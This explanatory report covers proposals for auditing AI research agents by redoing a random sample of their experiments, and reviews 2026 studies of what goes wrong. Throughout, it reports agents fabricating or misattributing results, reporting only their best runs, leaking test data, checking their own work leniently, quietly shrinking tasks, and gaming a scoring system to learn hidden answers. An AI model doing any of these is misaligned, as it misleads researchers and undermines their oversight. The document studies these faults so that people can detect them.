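# Having people independently redo a random sample of AI-run experiments

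## Why people would redo experiments that AI systems have run

An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, such as a code editor, a literature search and a computer cluster, so it can work through a long task with little supervision. Such agents have produced complete research papers since 2024, and in 2026 large AI companies use them every day in their own research. An agent can write the code for an experiment, run it, pick out the results and draft the report, often faster than a person can check its work.

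One proposal for dealing with the backlog comes from quality control in factories, where inspectors test a few items from each batch because nobody can test them all. Researchers would draw a random sample of the experiments that agents have run, redo each one independently, and compare their result with the one the agent reported. They could then use the share that fails to estimate how many of all the experiments are wrong or overclaimed, meaning that the conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, even if every number is correct. Redoing the work may also help people understand it better than reading reports would.

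### From question to report

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small language model learns arithmetic faster when its training examples are ordered by difficulty. She gives the question and a budget to an AI agent. The agent first plans the experiment by choosing which model to train, what data to use, how to measure success, and which baseline (standard method) the new method has to beat. It then writes the code and debugs it until it runs. Next, it runs the experiment, often dozens of times, with different settings and random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run, such as the model's starting weights), and restarts runs that crash. Finally, it decides which runs to count, which measure to put in the table and which comparison to put first in the summary, and writes the report.

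A person usually looks at the question at the start of this process and the report at the end. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its researchers use agents, reports that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. Over the previous six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But a person can intervene just to get a stuck agent moving again, without checking that the code measures what the report claims.

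In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave large groups of AI agents a topic or a whole field, mostly in optimisation theory and physical science, and told them to make progress and not to stop. After that, the researchers started and restarted sessions, supplied literature, and asked for papers, revisions and formal proofs. They contributed no scientific ideas and made no scientific corrections.

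Readers of a report are least able to see how its results were chosen. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists results picked after the fact from many attempts among the weaknesses that an agent's manuscript can hide. Suppose an agent tests whether the order of training examples matters, and in fact it makes no difference. If the agent runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent then reports only that one, its report reads just like the report of a single sound comparison.

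A record of the discarded runs would reveal the problem, but outsiders often cannot get one. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did) for only 38%. A laboratory's own staff can usually open the logs, but reading them takes time.

### How much there is to check

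In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). Soni took the figure from Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic also rated 26% of its AI research and development as work that its model Claude "leads", which means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises (Raj, *AI is now building AI*, 2026).

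OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified research under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. A researcher who wanted to follow everything the agents did would, on average, have to review about three days of activity for each day at work. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power grew considerably over the same period.

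These figures are self-reported. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Neither headline figure is a count of experiments. Many of the 30,000 agents may be fixing software, and an agent-workday may include ten experiments or none. Anyone setting up a checking programme will first have to count the experiments in their own organisation.

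Gusev and Bernal Neira come closer to estimating the checking burden directly. Their agents ran on one machine, using subscriptions that cost 800 dollars a month, and within a few weeks produced enough material for 45 potential papers and 8 proposed programmes of laboratory experiments. Reviewing all 53 items for correctness, novelty and usefulness would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months, at three days per item. The three days are an assumption, which Gusev and Bernal Neira think is too low. Most of the material is also theory, so the estimate does not apply directly to machine learning experiments, where a check may require training a model again.

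Other evidence points to the same shortage of human attention. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

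### Why reading the reports falls short

The easiest way to check a finished experiment is to read the report, as peer reviewers do for journals. Researchers have tested peer review by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers notice. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that reviewers miss most of the planted errors, agree with one another only weakly, and improve little with training. They cite this in defence of AI reviewers, which they think it is fair to compare with real human reviewers rather than ideal ones. The same findings matter when measuring how often AI agents get experiments wrong. If 15% of experiments were faulty and readers noticed one in three of those, they would report an error rate of 5%, and nobody would have a reason to doubt that figure.

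The planted-error tests used journal manuscripts, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those an agent makes. Reading will probably still work badly for AI-run experiments, because many faults don't show in the write-up. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's runs, for example, agents built a program that calculates lower bounds for a class of optimisation problems and issues a certificate with each bound, so that a separate checking program can confirm it. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit, also by an agent, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. When the agents rechecked the old records, 188 bounds passed, and a fresh set of runs with the repaired program certified 203.

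None of the original bounds turned out to be false, but the claim that all of them had valid certificates was an overclaim. Someone who read "269 of 289" in a draft would have had no reason to be suspicious, and finding the fault required examining the checking program. The incident does not show that people would have found it, since agents caught every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of before any person looked at the work.

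Peer review also relies on authors to answer for their work and to check it before reviewers do. When an agent runs the experiment and writes it up, the reviewers may be the first people to check it.

### What a programme can be for

People who propose redoing experiments may have any of three aims, and the design of a programme depends on which matters most.

One reason to redo experiments is to estimate the error rate, the share of experiments whose reported results are materially wrong or overclaimed. If people redo 100 experiments drawn at random from 10,000 and find 12 faulty, their best estimate is that 12% of the total, or about 1,200 experiments, are faulty. This doesn't tell them which experiments outside the sample are faulty. The sample has to be random and the checks accurate for this purpose, but it doesn't matter who does the checks.

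Random checks can also give whoever produces the results a reason to be careful, much as the possibility of a tax audit does for people filling in a return. It is less obvious who would feel that pressure when AI systems run the experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a human reviewer who accepts flawed work loses reputation, whereas an agent has no reputation to lose, although people can measure its record. The pressure would therefore have to fall mainly on the people who assign the work to agents and put their names to the results. They will only feel it if every experiment has some chance of selection, nobody knows beforehand which ones will be picked, and there are consequences when checkers find a problem.

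Another reason to redo experiments is to maintain researchers' own understanding. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that when a result took months to produce, researchers had to understand their work to produce it, so they could not sign off on more than they understood. With agents, a person can sign off on far more than they have read, and others can't tell from the signature whether they reviewed it. They add that researchers in a field may want people to understand certain results to keep control of the field's direction, even where agents judge the results just as well. If a programme is meant to maintain this understanding, the researchers who rely on the results have to redo the experiments themselves.

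The aims can conflict. A laboratory that pays an outside firm to redo a random 2% of its experiments may get a good estimate of its error rate without its own researchers understanding any more than before. If it lets each researcher redo whichever experiment interests them most, they will probably learn something, but the share of failures will be a poor guide to the rest of the experiments, since people tend to be curious about surprising results.

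### Four depths of reproduction

"Redoing" an experiment can mean anything from rerunning it at the press of a button to starting again with only the research question. Here, "reproduction" means any attempt by someone other than the original experimenter to obtain the reported result again, and it can be done at four depths.

- A rerun executes the original code on the original data.
- In a rewrite, the reproducer writes new code from the description of the method, without the original code.
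- A new-conditions test tries the result on fresh data, other models, other random seeds or another setting.
- A separate answer is a study of the same question by someone who has not seen the original design or result.

In the arithmetic example, a rerun would run the agent's scripts again on the same training examples. For a rewrite, a colleague would read how the agent sorted the examples and trained the model, then write new code to do the same. A new-conditions test might use a larger model. Someone attempting a separate answer would get only the question, and would have to decide for themselves what counts as a difficult example and what "faster" means. The four differ in how much work they take and in which faults they can expose. A rerun, for instance, will usually repeat any mistake in the original code.

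Other writers use conflicting terms. In some fields, "reproducing" a result means getting the same numbers from the same data and code, and "replicating" it means finding it again in new data. In others, the meanings are swapped. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a result "replicated" unless they know what the replicator did.

### Practices that come close

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose a similar scheme for work that AI reviewers have already passed. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field could hand over a kind of result to agent review once audits showed that agents judge it no worse than people do, and return it to human review if a later audit showed otherwise. Such an audit would measure the error rate after agent review, which may be lower than the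 rate among everything the agents produce. Gusev and Bernal Neira have so far checked only part of their own corpus. They found no major scientific error in that part, but they say this does not establish what fraction of the rest is sound.

Elsewhere, people look at a selection of AI-produced work, but they read it instead of redoing it, or they don't choose it at random. Gusev and Bernal Neira give two examples. ScientistTwo, a system that writes research papers, generated 86 papers, which its builders assessed mainly with AI reviewers, while human reviewers read 33. Some software teams now have a person review only the code changes they judge risky and leave the rest to automated tests and agents.

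Anthropic monitors its agents on a far larger scale. One monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, and a second system reviews the records afterwards, flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to people, Raj reports. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two in every 1,000, which would put the weekly total between 50 and 100 million transcripts. People see only the 50 highest-priority cases, so they learn little about the ordinary ones. The monitoring also concerns what agents do on the company's systems, and an agent can draw a wrong conclusion from an experiment without doing anything that should be blocked.

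Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to its internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk-assessment teams have. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. With this access, they could also redo a random sample of experiments if their task included it.

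## What goes wrong in AI-run experiments

An AI agent leaves behind code, logs and result files as well as a paper. Researchers who look for faults in AI-run experiments mostly compare the paper with this other material. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did so for 135 papers. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up problems to their own work and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The problems came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and as far as the scientists knew, nobody had published an answer to any of them.

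Nine agents attempted every problem. They had the original paper with its code and data, internet access and no time limit. They knew the rules in advance, including that every number in their own papers must trace to an entry in the logs. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then graded each submission four times against a list of specific questions. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the integrity check, which required passing every question about honest reporting. None met all the scientists' conditions.

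Results from Lee and colleagues and from other studies point to seven kinds of fault that a reproduction may have to find: code that does not do what the paper describes, invented results, misattributed numbers, reporting only the best of many runs, test data leaking into training, conveniently chosen benchmarks or metrics, and conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

### Code that does something else

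The most common fault the judge found was a mismatch between paper and code, which appeared in 90 submissions. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the judge's verdicts and described typical cases in *Beyond fabrication*. One paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. A third described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. One missing seed will rarely change a conclusion, but omitting the term means the simulation tested a different model from the one in the paper.

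Some mismatches go undetected because agents check their own work badly. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent never noticed the four missing runs. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58. In 34, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. In 21, it cut down the task without permission.

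In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues found similar mismatches by checking papers one result at a time. They had a coding agent extract every numerical result and figure label from 144 AI-written papers with code, for a total of 6,978 claims. The agent compared each claim with the code and any stored logs, and ran the code if that wasn't enough. It confirmed half the claims, could not check 28.8%, and marked 21.2% as "fabrications". The paper uses that word for any mismatch in the data, the procedure or the reported result, with or without signs of intent. About four-fifths of the mismatches were in the procedure.

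### Invented results

An invented result is a number that no experiment produced. In one conference submission that Chen and colleagues checked, a table gave a success rate of 85.5%, which the paper defined as the share of trials that reached their goal. The evaluation script added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 instead of counting trials. Another submission claimed a 15–30% improvement over rival methods on real data, but its code contained no such comparison, only typed-in scores and a comment about creating synthetic data "for demonstration".

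Chen and colleagues suggest that agents take these shortcuts when a research idea is too complex for them to implement. Typed-in or simulated values replaced part of the experiment in 44.6% of the procedure mismatches, and made-up data replaced real data in 64.6% of the data mismatches. Together these make up about 590 claims, or 8% of the claims checked. The figure is rough because an AI model sorted the mismatches by cause.

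An earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench (2025), had agents propose and test their own machine learning ideas. Lee and colleagues report that its developers found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of the tasks they gave to coding agents. That figure includes results that were real but invalid, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge found typed-in results presented as computed ones in only 2 of 135 submissions.

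### Misattributed numbers

When a number in an agent's paper has no support, the agent has usually taken it from the wrong place in its files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions and searched each agent's files by hand for their sources. They set aside 45 as settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 traced to the right result. The rest were unsupported: 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 appeared nowhere. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that looked easy to trace. After correcting for this, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

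One paper reported an error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but that number was a standard deviation from a different run. Another reported the baseline's fidelity (a measure of accuracy in quantum computing) of 0.9992 as its own method's. A third reported that its method multiplied the number of certain quantum operations by 1.57, but the matching 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

A reproducer who searches the files for a reported number will therefore often find it and wrongly conclude that it is supported. In the labelled samples, 87–95% of the unsupported numbers passed a simple search of this kind. The reproducer has to check which run produced the number and whether the paper describes that run.

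Both people who labelled the numbers belonged to the research team, but they worked without seeing each other's labels and agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled. The six numbers with no source may not be invented, since an agent can compute a value without saving it or quote one from earlier literature. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also left out whole numbers, so they would not have counted a false claim to have run ten seeds. Their result is therefore compatible with the judge's finding that 68 submissions claimed work the agent had never done.

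### The best of many runs

In InnovationEval, a 2026 study by David Owen of the research organisation Epoch AI, agents did many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. After Owen removed the selection that went beyond the task, little of the claimed improvement remained.

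Suppose a method makes no difference, and its score varies with the random seed along a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of 20 otherwise identical runs will then score, on average, about 0.9 points above the true mean. Averaging across several datasets tends to cancel out this kind of luck, because some scores are too high and others too low. But if the agent picks the best run separately for each dataset, all the scores tend to be too high, and averaging them does not help.

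Selection can also be part of a system's design. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out research and write papers. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems' language models could not have memorised the answers. Both systems score their experiments to decide which ones to report. The scoring step had access to test results and favoured experiments that did well on them, even when their training or validation results were weak. Test results are a fair measure of a method only if they aren't used to choose between candidates.

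The judge in *Into the Unknown* rarely found selective reporting, recording a failure on only 5% of its questions about it. Agents may do it less often when a scientist has set the research direction and the conduct rules forbid it, or the judge may have missed cases that left few traces. The verdicts alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Test data, benchmarks and metrics

Test data can also leak into a model's training or tuning, so that the model scores better on the test than it would on new data. The judge found that agents had used held-out data during development in 23 of the 135 submissions.

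Luo and colleagues tested whether two AI systems used the test labels by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of them. With 20% of the labels wrong, a model that has learnt the hidden rule perfectly will score only about 80%, so a score well above that suggests it has seen the test labels. Neither system had used them. But both sometimes made their own synthetic data or used only part of the data supplied, and did not mention this in their papers. A reader would assume that the scores came from the full, original dataset.

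Luo and colleagues studied how the systems choose benchmarks by asking them to pick four of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. They disguised the datasets with random names and listed the best previous score on each. The systems tended to pick either the datasets with high previous scores, which were the easier ones, or the first few in the list. The systems did not favour datasets on which their own methods did well.

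Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the systems picked whichever metric made their results look best. But the choice of metric depended on the order of the options in the task description, and the systems sometimes replaced a metric the user had asked for. A careless substitution can mislead readers as much as a deliberate one. For instance, if 95% of patients in a dataset are healthy, a program that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate but detects no disease.

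### Conclusions beyond the evidence

Suppose an agent trains one small model on one set of arithmetic problems, finds that ordering the examples by difficulty cuts training time by 5%, and concludes that ordering speeds up learning in language models. Anyone who reruns the code will get about 5% again, but a result from one model and one dataset doesn't show that ordering helps language models in general.

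The judge in *Into the Unknown* flagged misleading comparisons or conclusions in 21 submissions and misreported baseline results in 15. Misreporting a baseline can make a new method look better even when the method's own score is right. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, an independent evaluation of the original AI Scientist found experiments that did not support the conclusions drawn from them.

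### How the newest models do

The strongest recent agents make far fewer of these mistakes. GPT-6 Astra passed the *Into the Unknown* integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents passed on none. Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5% of the individual integrity questions, and its successor Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%. Astra passed 97.8% and failed none of the questions about whether the paper matched the code.

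Astra graded all the papers, including its own. To test whether this affected the verdicts, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. Claude also found the fewest integrity problems in the papers by OpenAI's agents. It failed them on 1.3% of the integrity questions, while Astra had failed them on 3.5%. Bias in Astra's grading is therefore unlikely to explain their lead, although 30 papers are too few to establish the exact ranking.

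Chen and colleagues' results also vary widely with the source of the papers. Two of their five groups came from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author. People helped write those papers, while the other three groups came from fully automated systems.

| Source of papers | Year | Papers with at least one mismatch | Claims with a mismatch | Claims the tool could not check |
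|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 2024 | 43.3% | 13.9% | 3.6% |
| MLR-Agent | 2025 | 50.0% | 50.9% | 7.4% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2025 | 59.3% | 11.7% | 68.5% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 2025 | 81.5% | 53.6% | 16.5% |
| FARS | 2026 | 10.0% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

FARS, the newest system, had mismatches in 3 of its 30 papers. One paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file recorded 2.2. Better models may explain much of the improvement, but FARS also divides the work among several agents. The AI Scientist used older models but started from code templates and fixed datasets, which Chen and colleagues suggest is why none of its mismatches involved the data.

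An experiment that ran from August to November 2026 had an even more favourable result. Almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories published 936 studies on the platform alphaXiv. According to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent preprints by people, without being told which were which. The agents' papers averaged 9.32 out of 10 for how well the claims fitted the evidence, against 7.23 for the human papers, and 9.02 against 7.00 for experimental rigour. The human papers scored higher for novelty and significance.

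The agents on alphaXiv also criticised one another's plans, repeated calculations after objections and withdrew faulty claims, so the scores partly reflect that checking. AI judges gave those scores, and AI reviewers have missed most faults of this kind before. The reviewers at Agents4Science raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 mismatches that Chen and colleagues' tool found in the conference's papers.

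### Why the rates cannot be averaged or carried over

These studies give failure rates from 0.4% to 84%, but averaging them would be meaningless because they count different things. In *Into the Unknown*, 84% of the submissions failed the integrity check, but only 20% of the integrity questions had a failing answer. Each submission was checked on about 18 questions and failed if any one answer was a fail. If a pass had required 90% of the questions instead of all of them, 31 submissions would have passed instead of 21.

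The rates also depend on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 submissions and passed 12, while Astra had passed 6. They disagreed on 8, and nobody has established which is closer to a human expert. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that scientists agreed with Astra about the direction of the research in every case and about scientific quality in roughly two-thirds, but it doesn't report how often they agreed with the integrity verdicts.

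Claims that nobody could check make comparison harder still. Among the accepted conference papers in FABSCORE, 11.7% of all claims had a mismatch, compared with 13.9% for the AI Scientist. But the tool could settle fewer than a third of the claims in the conference papers. Among those it settled, 37% had a mismatch, compared with 14% for the AI Scientist.

FABSCORE probably missed many faults as well. Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 mismatches it flagged in 30 papers, so it rarely raised a false alarm, but nobody searched the papers for faults it missed. Chen and colleagues also tried a version built on a different coding agent. It raised more false alarms, but the experts confirmed 270 of the mismatches it found in the same 30 papers. Unless the two versions divided the papers into claims very differently, the version used for the published rates missed at least 128 of those 270 mismatches.

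None of these studies measures the error rate that a checking programme needs to know. A paper that reports ten seeds when the agent ran nine fails the integrity check, though its conclusion may well be sound. A paper that matches its code and logs can also describe a badly designed experiment. In the case studies behind AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents handled the engineering competently, but the researchers whose questions the agents worked on rejected both papers.

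A laboratory's own work will also differ from these tests. The agents in *Into the Unknown* worked alone on open problems, whereas a laboratory's agents may run routine experiments with tested code and a person who steps in. OpenAI reports that by October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. These figures measure success rather than honest reporting, but if faults vary as much between kinds of work, a single rate for a laboratory would hide large differences. A laboratory can use these studies to decide which faults to look for, but it has to measure how often they occur in its own work.

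### What evidence exposes each fault

Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether research by the two systems contained one of four faults: a poor choice of benchmark, leaked data, a misused metric, or selection of results after the fact. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the final paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. The logs helped most with choices the system had made along the way, and the code helped with faulty implementations.

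Even with everything available, about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. Some faults show up only when someone collects new data or reruns the experiment. The table shows what each kind of evidence can reveal about each fault, assuming the agent kept complete records.

| Fault | Paper | Code | Logs and result files | New runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code does not match the paper | Rarely shows it | Shows the procedure actually used | Show the real settings, such as the number of seeds | Show it if someone writes new code from the paper's description |
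| Invented result | Only if the number is impossible or contradicts another | Shows typed-in scores or made-up data | Contain no run that produced the number | Usually give a different number |
| Misattributed number | Only if it contradicts another number | May show which script filled which table | Show which run the number came from | Give a different number, unless the right value happens to be close |
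| Best of many runs reported alone | Only if the agent discloses it | May contain the selection step | Show the discarded runs | Tend to give lower scores with fresh seeds |
| Test data leaks into training | Sometimes, if the description is detailed | Shows how the agent split and used the data | May show tuning on test scores | Tend to give lower scores on fresh data |
| Convenient benchmark or metric | An expert may notice an odd choice | Shows the metric actually computed | May show the alternatives the agent saw or tried | Show whether the result holds on other benchmarks or metrics |
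| Conclusion beyond the evidence | Often shows it, if the reader compares results with conclusions | Shows the limits of what the agent tested | May contain contrary results that the paper omits | Show whether the conclusion holds for other models or settings |

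## Choosing how much of an experiment to redo

A reproduction can expose faults only in the parts of an experiment that the reproducer redoes. Someone who reuses the agent's code, data or choice of baseline also inherits any mistakes in them. Choosing how much to redo therefore means deciding which parts of the agent's work the reproducer gets to see.

| Depth | What the reproducer receives | What they do not receive |
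|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Code, data, settings and random seeds | Nothing, except perhaps the reported numbers until the run has finished |
| Rewrite | Data and the written description of the method | The code and logs, and the reported numbers until the new code is final |
| New-conditions test | The claim and the method, as code or as a description | The original data, models or seeds, depending on what the test replaces |
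| Separate answer | The research question and a budget | The design, code, results and report |

The arithmetic experiment can show what each depth adds. Suppose the agent trained a small model on problems sorted from easy to hard, and trained an identical model on the same problems in random order. It reports that the sorted run reached 90% accuracy on the test problems after 8,000 training steps and the random run after 10,000, and concludes that sorting by difficulty cuts the training language models need by 20%. The work has four faults:

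- The agent copied the 8,000 from the wrong run. The right number was 8,400.
- Its sorting script worked on the whole file of problems, so the sorted run also trained on the test problems. The random run did not.
- It used one random seed and one size of model, but drew a conclusion about language models in general.
- It tuned the learning rate (how much each step changes the model) for sorted training, then used the same rate for random order. The report mentions this without comment.

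### Rerunning the original code

A rerun of the arithmetic experiment gives 8,400 steps instead of 8,000, which exposes the copying mistake and reduces the saving to 16%. But the script again puts the test problems into the training data, so 8,400 is also wrong, even though the rerun appears to confirm it.

A rerun will reproduce some invented results. For example, Chen and colleagues found a script that produced its success rate by adding noise to a typed-in 0.85, so every rerun will give about 85%. If an agent reported only the best of 20 random seeds, a rerun with that seed will return the same lucky score. Reruns are good at exposing reported numbers that the code does not produce, either because the agent took them from another run or because the necessary code is missing.

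The best evidence on how often results hold up when redone comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), in which 865 researchers assessed claims from social and behavioural science papers dating from 2009 to 2018. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work. SCORE uses "reproducibility" for repeating the same analysis on the same data, with or without the original code, so its figures cover both reruns and rewrites. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers in this part of the project. The team tried to reproduce 143 papers and obtained the reported result at least approximately for 74% of them and precisely for 54%. Where the original researchers had shared both data and code, the figures were 91% and 77%, which means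 the team did not reproduce about one in eleven of these papers even approximately.

A successful redo at this depth confirms that the researchers reported their analysis accurately, but WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* points out that it does not confirm that the theory is sound or the measurements valid.

How much a rerun covers also depends on where it starts. *Evaluating the reproducibility and verifiability of nutrition research* describes a case in which the reproducers had to travel from the United States to France because the original team allowed access to its data only on its own servers. They reviewed the code beforehand, ran it on the final dataset, and got the published numbers apart from small differences in the second or third decimal place. But the original team had already prepared that dataset, so the rerun could not have exposed a mistake in turning the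 raw records into the final data. Likewise, a rerun of an agent's experiment that begins with saved model scores checks much less than one that begins with the raw data and trains the model again.

### Rewriting the code from the description

For a rewrite, a colleague gets the arithmetic problems and the agent's description of its method, and writes her own code. She sets the test problems aside before sorting the rest. Her sorted run needs 9,200 steps and her random run 10,000, so the saving falls to 8%. She knows from the mismatch that something is wrong, and she can find the leak by comparing her code with the agent's. However, she used the learning rate specified in the agent's description, so her comparison is still unfair to random order.

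A rewrite generally exposes faults that are in the code but not in the description. It repeats a badly chosen metric, a weak baseline or a flaw in the data, because the reproducer follows the same plan with the same material.

Attempts to reproduce a result fail more often when researchers have to write new code than when they rerun the original. When SCORE's researchers had to write their own code, they got exactly the reported result less than half the time, Zimmer (2026) reports in the New York Times, compared with 77% when they had both data and code. When they also had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as census records, they matched 11% of results precisely and 38% approximately, according to the Center for Open Science. Writing new code may not explain the whole gap, because researchers who share their code may be more careful, and some journals that require sharing also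 check the results before publication.

A failed rewrite does not always mean the original result was wrong. WesternU lists other possible causes, including incomplete documentation, differences between computing environments and mistakes by the person doing the reproduction. Incomplete documentation seems to be a large part of the problem. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reproduce social science results by writing new code from the papers' methods. They traced most errors to papers that did not fully specify what the researchers had done, and fewer to agents that misunderstood or ignored the description.

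*A Verification Report of Three Meta-Analyses in Transcranial Direct-Current Stimulation—Motor Learning Research* describes an attempt to recalculate 47 effect sizes that three reviews had taken from earlier studies. Only 16 matched or came close. In most cases the review did not make clear how the number had been calculated, so the researchers tried different inputs to find a match. This can uncover an undocumented method, but it makes a match less convincing, because someone who tries enough variants may reach the reported number by luck. Withholding that number until the new code is final prevents this.

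A laboratory that checks its own agents has an advantage over these teams because it usually has the original code. The reproducer can finish the rewrite without looking at that code, then compare the two versions to find where they differ. If they differ because the description left something out, the original result may be right, but the report still needs correcting.

When a rewrite disagrees with the original and the cause remains unclear, a second rewrite can help. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* describes reimplementations of 11 published analyses that use brain recordings to detect whether a patient who cannot respond is following spoken commands. For two of them, the researchers also obtained a second version, whose writer had only the publications and no access to the first. If two such versions agree with each other but not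 with the original, the original code is the most likely cause. If they disagree with each other, the description is probably ambiguous or one of the rewriters made a mistake.

Rewrites take far more effort than reruns, especially in machine learning. According to *PaperBench*, a 2025 test of how well AI agents replicate research papers, an expert can need tens of hours just to grade one attempt.

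### Testing the result under new conditions

After fixing the leak, the colleague trains the small model with five new random seeds. The sorted runs need 9,300 steps on average and the random runs still need 10,000, so the smaller saving was not just luck. She then tries a model four times the size and finds no difference between sorted and random order, so the agent's general conclusion about language models doesn't hold.

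She would have learnt much less if she had kept the agent's script. New seeds would not have removed the test problems from the training data, and the script would have leaked a new file of problems in the same way. Testing under new conditions exposes only the faults that depend on what was changed, so it works best after someone has checked or rewritten the code.

One useful change is to supply data that contains no real effect. The brain-recording researchers ran their 11 analyses on recordings made without the study's commands, so any apparent response to a command was a false positive. The equivalent in the arithmetic experiment would be to sort the problems by randomly assigned difficulty scores. With the agent's script, the sorted run would still train on the test problems and probably still do better, which would show that difficulty was not the reason.

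In SCORE, new data confirmed results much less often than a repeat of the same analysis did. The researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 papers with independent data, and 49% of the attempts produced a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The average effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. Some shrinkage is expected when journals prefer striking results, because studies that overestimate an effect by luck are more likely to get published. Agents that report the best of many runs will produce the same kind of overestimate.

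A failure under new conditions is harder to interpret than a failed rerun. The original result may have been wrong, it may be true only under the conditions the agent tested, or the new test may have been too small to detect a real effect. An experiment with AI researchers at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart.

#### A result that did not transfer

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 at predicting which of two chat replies people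 prefer. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between candidates. They also found that agents took shortcuts none of the researchers had predicted. Agents tried many random seeds and kept the best model, and they used the scoring system to work out some of the hidden answers. On mathematics and coding tasks, they exploited patterns in the data that gave the answers away, or got the answers by other means without learning from the weak teacher.

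Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says the team detected and disqualified such entries. Disqualifying them doesn't remove the advantage of choosing among the remaining methods by their scores on the same test. Nobody has reported how much of the 0.97 came from this advantage, and rerunning the selected method would not reveal it, because the rerun would only reproduce that method's score.

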